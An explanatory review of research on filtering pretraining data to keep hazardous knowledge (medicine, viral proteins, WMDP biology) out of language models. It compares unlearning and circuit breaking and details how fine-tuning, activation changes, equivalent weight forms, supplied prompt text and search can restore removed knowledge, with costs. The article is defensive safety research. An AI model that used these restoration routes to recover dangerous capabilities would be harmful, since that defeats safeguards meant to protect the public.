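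Document filtering had a much smaller effect partly because medical text is spread across so many documents. The classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37% of documents, so the filter left many medical passages in the corpus.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the fitted line below the smallest model trained. The measure also favours token filtering, which exempts words such as "catheter" from training. A model that has never practised predicting that word will predict it badly, whatever it has learned about catheters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for loss masking, and it is one reason they also had the largest models answer questions.

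Filtering is less effective when it starts later in training. In a series of models with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford started masking medical tokens at different points in training. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about a tenth as effective by the same measure. A developer who filters only midtraining data to save effort would probably get a much weaker result.

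### Exams and open questions

After some training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and the other in the style of the US licensing exam. The document-filtered model did somewhat better than the token-filtered models on the US-style questions, and the unfiltered model did substantially better than all of them on both sets. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not noticeably affect other sciences or the humanities. These results are much more modest than a factor of 7,000 might suggest, but they support the same conclusion.

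The researchers also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct, but the figure caption gives factors of three and up to twenty. Document filtering had a milder effect. Answers to ordinary, non-medical requests were about as good as before.

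Individual answers show more clearly what was missing. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The document-filtered model linked botulism to food but named the wrong organisms. A model trained with masked medical tokens attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with tokens removed had learned only the everyday meaning of "cold", and explained that it is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

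All of these answers are fluent, and none includes a warning that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A developer who removes a subject from the training data will usually want the model to say that it can't help, which takes further training.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject might not be able to learn to refuse questions on it, because it first has to recognise them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline health questions and answer all others normally, then evaluated them on questions of both kinds that were not used in training.

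The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. Masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly behind on medical ones. Its earlier poor result may therefore have more to do with training on refusal sentences than with document filtering.

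Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, and that this is all it needs to refuse. To test this, they fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity. The classifiers distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as models grew. The classifiers were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. So a developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer those about neurology while refusing those about infections.

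### Proteins from viruses

The most recent of these experiments, reported by Maiwald and colleagues in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tests filtering on protein sequences. Each token is an amino acid, and the models learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. A filter can identify viral proteins by their existing taxonomic labels, which avoids most of the uncertainty of classifying web text.

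In one test, the researchers used the model to predict the effects of mutations. For each mutation, they compared the probability the model gave to the new amino acid with the probability it gave to the original. They ranked the mutations by this score and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how removing all viral proteins, 0.9% of the sequences, changed the results on viruses.

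| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Only the last two changes in correlation are statistically significant. At every size, the loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. Each row compares single training runs, so the exact sizes of the steps are uncertain, but the effect on loss grew at every step.

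Much of the damage was to one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. For the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of measurements from this family. Those six account for a little over half of the drop across all 31 viral sets. The researchers could not be confident of a decline in any other family. On the nine sets from the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. The Retroviridae also accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss among the families with enough sequences to measure.

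The unfiltered models were best at this family, and Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally hurt most where the unfiltered model had been strongest. As with Chen's weak baseline, a filter can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official control lists, but by only 0.070 on those from listed pathogens other than influenza A, and by 0.008 on influenza A. The average drop in performance on "viral proteins" therefore overstates the effect on many of the viruses that biosecurity officials worry about most.

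Removing more data brought diminishing returns. A filter that removed only the viral families that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. At the same model size, the broadest filter, which removed all viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives, took out 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 0.161. The narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed, which suggests that the models needed data on a particular family to model it well.

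### Why the gap grows with size

In both the medical and the protein experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues note that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Large filtered models still know more than small filtered models, but unfiltered models improve faster as they grow, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens.

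The protein results show this most directly. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. The two models gained almost the same amount on non-viral mutations. A larger filtered model presumably gets better at viral proteins because it has learned more from other organisms about how proteins work in general, but it lacks whatever can be learned only from viral sequences.

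For the medical models, the slowdown formula gives the same explanation. Loss falls with compute $C$ roughly as a power law, so write the unfiltered model's loss on medical text as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's as $bC^{-\beta}$. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowers the exponent, so $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

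$$S(C) = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The exponent on $C$ is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute even though the filtered model's own loss keeps falling. For example, if $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, using 100 times the compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. But the filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before.

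The widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models helps if the danger comes from a filtered model being nearly as good as the best unfiltered ones. It may only delay the danger if what matters is a fixed level of ability, because a large enough filtered model may still reach that level. The trend might also reverse at larger sizes if the few samples that slip through the filter are enough for a very capable model to learn from. Rathi and Radford call this "U-shaped" scaling. The largest language model in any of these comparisons has 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, so applying the published trends to current systems requires a very long extrapolation.

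### From proxies to hazardous tasks

None of these experiments tests whether a person could do more harm with the unfiltered model than with the filtered one. WMDP measures factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that helping with a biological weapon may also require abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. Their models had no instruction training, so they could not have guided anyone through a procedure. For protein models, no benchmark yet translates a change in correlation into a change in biological risk.

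A model that scores near chance on WMDP might still help with a dangerous task by troubleshooting equipment or planning an experiment, since those skills also come from harmless text. The score is good evidence that the model lacks particular facts, but biologists would have to judge how much those facts matter to an attacker.

The topics filtered in these experiments are also relatively easy to separate from other material. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an unsettled case, because attacking and defending computers require much the same knowledge. It also asks whether filtering works equally well across languages and types of data. The protein results are encouraging for types of data.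 But O'Brien's web corpus was in English, and a blocklist of English terms would miss many documents about the same viruses in Russian or Chinese.

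## Whether the missing knowledge stays missing under further fine-tuning

A filtered model that scores near chance on the removed subject at release can still learn it, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on text about that subject. Whether filtering protects an open-weight model depends largely on how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge. Whether filtering is worth the effort also depends on this, since developers can instead suppress knowledge in a finished model without a new pretraining run.

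### Suppressing knowledge in a finished model

Refusal training is the simplest method. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until a refusal is the most likely reply to any similar request. The loss depends only on the reply, so the facts needed to answer the request can stay in the network.

Unlearning methods often work on the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Li and colleagues published one such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark, and it has become the usual baseline in tests of tamper resistance. RMU pushes the activations for target-domain text towards a random vector $u$ and holds the activations for other text near their original values. In outline, its loss is

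$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ gives the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ those of the original. $F$ is text from the target domain, $R$ is text from the retained domain, $c$ sets the length of the random vector, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to put on preserving everything else. If RMU works, a passage about a virus reaches the later layers as noise.

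Circuit breaking has a similar two-part loss but no fixed random vector. O'Brien and colleagues applied it by training LoRA adapters at six layers to make the activations for harmful text orthogonal to the original ones (zero similarity) while keeping the activations for harmless text unchanged.

Latent adversarial training adds simulated attacks. At each training step, a search finds a change $\delta$ to the activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the update then trains the model to behave well despite that change:

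$$\min_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta, \delta)$$

where $L$ is high when the model misbehaves. The purpose is to find abilities that the model no longer shows and train against those too. O'Brien's team combined this with circuit breaking. The combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone, though it withstood some adversarial prompts better.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

All of these losses can be low while the knowledge stays in the network. The network only has to divert its activity when the forbidden subject comes up, which is a much smaller change than undoing what it learned about that subject in pretraining. This diversion is the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described, and a little further training can remove it.

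Further training can undo a safeguard even when it is unrelated to the subject. In O'Brien's experiment, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. A law firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without intending to or noticing.

Loss curves suggest the same explanation. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, which raised its loss on medical text far above that of their filtered models. When they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the RMU model's loss dropped almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually.

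Newer methods hold up better, at least in small tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat answers from the target domain as rejected ones. NPO lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%, close to chance. Three passes over a small set of relearning examples raised it to 51%, and increasing the set to 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's own addition to NPO, accuracy stayed at 26% after the three passes and rose to 36% with 60 examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes another addition, which targets the less prominent components of a model's activations. It also reduces relearning, even when the models compared start from equal accuracy, but does not prevent it. Sixty examples are a very mild test, so neither result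 shows that these methods would withstand as much fine-tuning as filtering does.

### Filtered models under thousands of steps

The usual measure of tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with one that never had the safeguard. If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ tokens of fine-tuning on the target domain, and $\bar\theta$ is the unfiltered model, the measure is

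$$T = \min\{\,t : L_F(\theta_t) \le L_F(\bar\theta)\,\}$$

where $L_F$ is the loss on target-domain text. Some researchers use accuracy on questions instead.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. Each run went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The circuit-broken models soon performed as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models improved, but the researchers report that they ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. They estimate that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to further fine-tuning as the methods applied after training.

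It was also the longest such test at the time. The longest run in each of ten earlier studies lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps. Steps vary in size, but measured by examples processed, O'Brien's runs were about two and a half times as long as the longest earlier ones.

Filtering had one weak spot. When the team altered the filtered models' activations instead of retraining their weights, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. They did not improve in the same way on fill-in questions, so the team suspects the alteration made them better at guessing. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models reduced this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues use the term "resistance" rather than "robustness" because they don't expect a filtered model to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

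Rathi and Radford's claim that their filters are ten times as robust as unlearning holds only for their strongest filter, which removes medical tokens from the training data. They fine-tuned their medical models on research papers until each one matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning, with the filtered model needing 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with the loss masked on medical tokens needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with those tokens removed needed 13 times as many.

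*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a larger advantage for document filters. A model unlearned with RMU recovered after 13 million tokens of target-domain text, while a weakly filtered model took 85 million and a strictly filtered one took 92 million. In all three experiments, the effect of filtering lasted longer than that of the unlearning or circuit breaking the researchers compared it with, but the advantage ranged from 1.5 times to more than ten times.

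### Adding false documents

O'Brien's team added false documents to the midtraining data, hoping to make filtered models harder to retrain. If a filtered model had learned wrong answers, anyone teaching it the right ones would presumably have to overcome the wrong ones first. Anthropic researchers had already changed what a model believed by fine-tuning it on invented documents.

The team had a Claude model write two altered versions of the hazardous papers. One changed names, numbers and technical terms too subtly for a non-expert to notice. The other replaced the dangerous content with high-school-level material about the parts of a cell, and was close to nonsense.

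The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly when the team measured it with multiple-choice questions. The documents did not help on the other tests, and sometimes they made the models easier to attack, perhaps because the models had become better at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that rewriting each document separately left the models without a coherent set of false beliefs. For example, one rewritten paper might attribute a disease to one invented gene, and the next might attribute it to another. Documents that agreed with one another might work better, but the team did not test this.

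### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Resistance to fine-tuning can seem greater when measured in steps or tokens than in dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues took protein models that had never seen viral sequences and fine-tuned them on the sequences they had missed. On average, the models caught up with the unfiltered ones at every size. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Side effects were small: at 650 million parameters, fine-tuning raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral ones.

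Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars. They treat this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but O'Brien's filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of those runs, so full recovery would cost more. Even 500 dollars would be trivial compared with the cost of pretraining a model of that size.

O'Brien and colleagues largely concede that computing power is no obstacle, since someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. They argue instead that suitable data is scarce. From the $200,000 spent on WMDP, they infer that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert input. Data on genuinely dangerous methods should be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. Maiwald and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting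 that a suitable dataset may not be available and that some people don't know how to fine-tune a language model.

The argument is reasonable but largely untested. Part of the $200,000 went to thousands of expert-checked questions, which someone retraining a model would not necessarily need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly understood how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect on a model. The obstacle also depends on the field. Maiwald's team, for example, left data collection out of its cost estimates because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

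If data is the bottleneck, controlling access to the most hazardous data would make filtering more useful. Maiwald's team found some support for this, because its models needed data from a viral family to model that family well. But when the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation with measurements on viral proteins still rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also benefited from this training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Harmless fine-tuning therefore partly restored the missing ability, whereas in O'Brien's test it had no such effect.

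### Equivalent forms of the same network

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so two models can answer every prompt identically and still learn at different speeds. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could explain the apparent resistance of O'Brien's filtered model. They changed the filtered model's weights to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly, without changing either model's answers. They then fine-tuned the two original and two altered models for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions kept out of training, averaged over three runs.

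| Model | Form | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 60.0% |
| Filtered | Original | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Faster-learning equivalent | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Slower-learning equivalent | 42.7% |

The faster form closed more than half of the 15-point gap between the original models. On the training questions it closed the whole gap, scoring 69.3% against the unfiltered model's 68.9%. The slower form of the unfiltered model scored below the original filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text.

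Rosati and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion early in the paper than in the discussion. They first call the O'Brien results artefacts of the form in which O'Brien's team released its models, but later describe their own finding as "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". The experiment supports the more cautious conclusion better. It had three runs per version and was about a thirtieth as long as O'Brien's. With only 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little. Rosati's team also didn't test a faster form of the unfiltered model, which might have restored its lead. The test used all the WMDP biology questions, including those that a model can answer from the options alone, so some of what the models learned may have been how to guess.

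The paper's mathematical argument doesn't depend on these results. It proves that the amount of information a model holds about a subject cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. In the simplest example, the input $X$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. A developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so that it outputs zero whatever the input and reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is

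$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and the slope of this loss at $a = 0$ is −1. A single training step of size one therefore moves $a$ to 1, and every answer is then correct. Real networks are far more complicated, but one counterexample is enough to rule out a general guarantee. A model can know nothing about a subject and still be able to learn it almost immediately. A developer who wants to claim a minimum level of resistance would need to test the equivalent forms that an attacker could easily produce, and report the result for the fastest.

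### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering withholds the unwanted text but gives the model no other signal about the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi put some of the withheld text to use by training against it. Their target domain is medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Ordinary pretraining runs on the filtered corpus $\mathcal{D}_\rho$, and each step lowers the next-token loss $\ell$:

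$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_t \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_\rho)$$

After every 50 such steps comes one step in the opposite direction, on the most medical of the removed documents, $\mathcal{D}_F$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_F)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression, which was 5 for all but the largest model and 3 for that one. The second step is called gradient ascent, because it raises the loss and so makes the model worse at predicting medical text. (These formulas leave out the optimiser, which adjusts each update using a running record of earlier ones.)

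Gradient ascent has a poor reputation as an unlearning method because it tends to damage a finished model's other abilities. During pretraining, however, 50 ordinary steps follow each ascent step and can repair damage to the retained subjects. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this may be why gradient ascent worked better than the six more elaborate objectives they tried.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. The researchers applied RMU to the document-filtered model.

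| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, regaining the missing knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering alone, and about 14 times as much as with RMU. DETER reduced other abilities modestly. Relative to the unfiltered model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with DETER and 0.44 with document filtering, while the loss on medical questions rose by 4.09 with DETER and 1.27 with document filtering.

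A model's initial ignorance can be a misleading guide to whether the knowledge will stay missing. The researchers kept separate optimiser records for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. When they used a single shared record at the smallest model size, the suppression looked far stronger, raising the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so the model recovered just as quickly. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

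Two million tokens is still very little text. The papers in O'Brien's test averaged about 6,200 tokens each, so DETER raises the requirement from about 16 papers to about 335. That is no obstacle in a field as widely published as medicine, but it might be in one where usable text is scarce. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they have not yet tested a hazardous subject, a larger model, or the combination of ascent steps and token filtering, which they consider promising.

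### Why the budgets differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi's largest model recovered within 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone. The strictly filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering* took 92 million, and O'Brien's models had not recovered after 305 million. Such large differences come more from how researchers define recovery than from the quality of the filters.

A model's loss on medical papers falls as it learns their vocabulary, phrasing and layout, long before it has learned much medicine. The unfiltered model in such a comparison has had no special training on research papers, so a filtered model can match its loss partly by adapting to the style. Answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact, so O'Brien's accuracy test is probably harder to pass, although a model can also improve on it by learning to guess.

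The level of knowledge that fine-tuning has to restore also matters. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion tokens for the largest, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien's. A small, briefly trained model has little medical knowledge, so it is easy to match.

Filters also differ in how much of the targeted material they miss. A document filter misses much of the medical material in ordinary web text, so the filtered model starts fine-tuning with some medical knowledge. The hazardous topics in WMDP are narrower, and O'Brien's blocklist removed text on them very broadly. This would help explain why document filtering barely outlasted RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiment but held up so well in O'Brien's.

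Every result depends on how hard the researchers tried to undo their own safeguards. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the fine-tuning settings that restored each model fastest. O'Brien's team also tuned its attacks but warns that others could do better. A failed attempt to restore a capability therefore does not prove that it cannot be restored.

### Whether recovery gets cheaper as models grow

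Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need more. Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering show that part of this disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Between their smallest and largest models, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by about a quarter. Pretraining grew in proportion to model size, so the tokens needed fell by a factor of about 12 as a share of pretraining tokens. But larger models use more compute per token, so the compute needed for recovery rose about sevenfold. Rathi and Radford also scaled up pretraining with model size, while Maiwald's team trained every model on the same number of tokens.

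The choice of unit doesn't explain everything, because the larger protein models also needed more tokens in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind the unfiltered model, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation of why the gap widens while relearning becomes easier. In one experiment, they trained small models on chess games but masked the loss on moves that a player makes when in check. The models could read these moves but got no practice in predicting them. The researchers then measured how much probability a model gives to legal escapes from check, relative to moves that leave the king in danger. If a model trains on a fraction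 $f$ of the masked moves, its odds of a legal escape are approximately

$$\text{odds}_f = f \cdot \text{odds}_1 + (1-f) \cdot \text{odds}_0$$

where $\text{odds}_1$ belongs to a model that trains on all of these moves and $\text{odds}_0$ to one that trains on none. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 with full training and 10 to 1 with none. A model that trains on a tenth of the moves then has odds of 19 to 1. The $\text{odds}_0$ term represents what the rest of the game teaches about check. As models improve, $\text{odds}_1$ pulls away from $\text{odds}_0$, so the deficit grows. But the models are also getting better at chess in general, which leaves less to learn once the missing moves return.

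When Marosi and Antal restored the masked moves, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period that included none of those moves. They also taught the same models an arbitrary rule for responding to check, which a new model learns about as easily as the real one. The arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real rule, so the models had a head start on the skill they had missed, beyond being quick to learn in general.

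Relearning also took less training as the models progressed. Marosi and Antal measured progress by how far, in log odds, a normally trained model at the same stage exceeded the set level of skill. One unit of log odds is, for example, the difference between 50% and 73%. Each additional unit reduced the training needed for relearning about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in a notation for molecules.

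This result is compatible with Maiwald's because the two experiments used different targets. Marosi and Antal measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Maiwald's filtered models had to match an unfiltered model of the same size, and that target rises as models grow. The fixed level is usually more relevant to misuse, and by that measure a filter of constant quality should offer less protection with each generation of models. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering only delays a capability.

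The researchers' evidence is strongest for skills closely tied to the rest of the training data. For example, someone who understands how chess pieces move already knows most of what it takes to escape from check. But the pattern also held for a 7-billion-parameter model that had missed most of its training text on the programming language Rust. The researchers did not test hazardous biology, and a model may learn less about a specific laboratory method from ordinary science than it learns about Rust from other programming languages.

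## Knowledge supplied in the prompt or inferred from what remains

Fine-tuning puts missing knowledge back into a model's weights, but a user may not need it there. A model's answers also depend on its context, which whoever writes the prompt chooses and which filtering the training data doesn't change. Models practise using context throughout pretraining, for example when a news article names a minister in its first line and mentions her again ten paragraphs later. A model that has never seen a virology paper can still apply this skill to one in its prompt.

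Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, discuss how removed knowledge can return through the prompt. Let $M$ be a model that knows an unwanted subject, $\hat M$ the same model without that knowledge, and $x$ a question about the subject. They argue that an attacker can write a prompt for which

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x)$$

In the paper's example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger leaves its component concepts in place, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A short definition in the prompt then restores the concept. The paper is about unlearning and reports no experiments, but its argument also applies to filtering, since the best that unlearning could achieve is a model like one that never saw the data.

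### An open-book biology test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use text supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had a Claude model write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to be answerable from memory by experts, but hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for them with it. The models being tested answered once from memory ("closed-book") and once with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

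The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, so it can work whether the knowledge comes from the weights or the prompt.

Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained solved examples instead of source text. When the team put 16 answered questions before each new question, filtering alone protected models less well than circuit breaking, and models with both defences were robust. But none of the defences the team tested, alone or together, stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

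Data filtering and circuit breaking therefore make up for each other's weaknesses only while nobody changes the model's weights. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and a filtered model without circuit breaking can use whatever information the user supplies in the prompt.

The team designed the open-book test's questions so that a layperson could answer them from the abstract. Success on the test therefore doesn't show that a model with 6.9 billion parameters could follow or adapt a long procedure. A more capable model could presumably do more with the same paper, so the test may understate the problem for current systems.

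### Who controls the context

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users put in the prompt, but nobody does this for a downloaded model. The model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage for such a company. If the company keeps sensitive papers in a database for approved users only, it can log each use, withdraw one person's access, or correct a document without training another model. It would also have to restrict the model's web searches, because the model could otherwise find many of the same papers online.

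Filtering may also make misuse easier to notice. An unfiltered model can answer a one-line question from memory, but a filtered one needs the source text in its context. According to a reply in the online discussion of a related method by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the developer of a closed model can monitor this text and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The reply also mentions the extra computation needed if the model must first read millions of tokens of virology.

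Filtering can help even a company that monitors its model. A reliable monitor could block dangerous answers from an unfiltered model too, but monitors make mistakes, and a long virology paper in a prompt is probably easier to detect than a short, carefully worded question. Shumailov and colleagues are less optimistic about monitoring, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and users can split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Even a refusal can reveal information by confirming that a particular recipe is worth pursuing.

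### Search tools

A model with a search tool can find the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would add little to what a person could do, because the person could use the same tool directly. This is a fair point about a chatbot that looks up one passage, but it is much less convincing for a model that runs dozens of searches, discards the irrelevant papers and explains the rest to someone who could not have understood them.

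O'Brien's team found that a filtered model can use a passage supplied in its prompt. They tested only the models, so they didn't measure how much this helps a person who doesn't know which passage to look for. An experiment could measure this by giving non-experts a harmless but difficult laboratory-planning task and comparing three groups: one with search alone, one with search and a filtered model, and one with search and an unfiltered model.

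### Working out a fact that no document states

Even if no prompt or search tool supplies a censored fact, a model might infer it from hints in the rest of its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples about five large cities identified only by code names. Each example gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one, such as the 16,900 km between "City 50337" and Sydney.

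One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second usually leaves two candidates, and a third generally identifies it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with ones it had memorised.

They then asked the model which city each code name stood for (City 50337 was Paris, for example), without letting it write out any reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, whereas guessing among the five cities would average 20%. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which food was common in a coded city, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

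GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that the models inferred the cities during fine-tuning rather than when questioned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

The experiment is an imperfect analogy for filtering, because the models already knew about Paris and only had to work out which code referred to it. A model trained on filtered data would have to infer a fact it had never seen. Another of the team's tasks is a closer analogy. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could often state the function that produced them, including uncommon ones such as $x + 883$, but they struggled with more complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences in settings that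 matter for safety, where the reasoning would be much more complex. Realistic training data would also contain many irrelevant documents alongside the hints.

### Combining known facts

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term for conclusions a model reaches without the reasoning appearing in its context. The coded cities are one example. Another is answering immediately when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to retrieve the year, 1989, and then the winner, Camilo José Cela, without writing the year down. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

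In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned earlier models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. This weakens the case for relying on filtering, because a model that learns one missing fact may be able to combine it with the many real facts it already has.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, measured the change across models using questions they had to answer without any written reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon).

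| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
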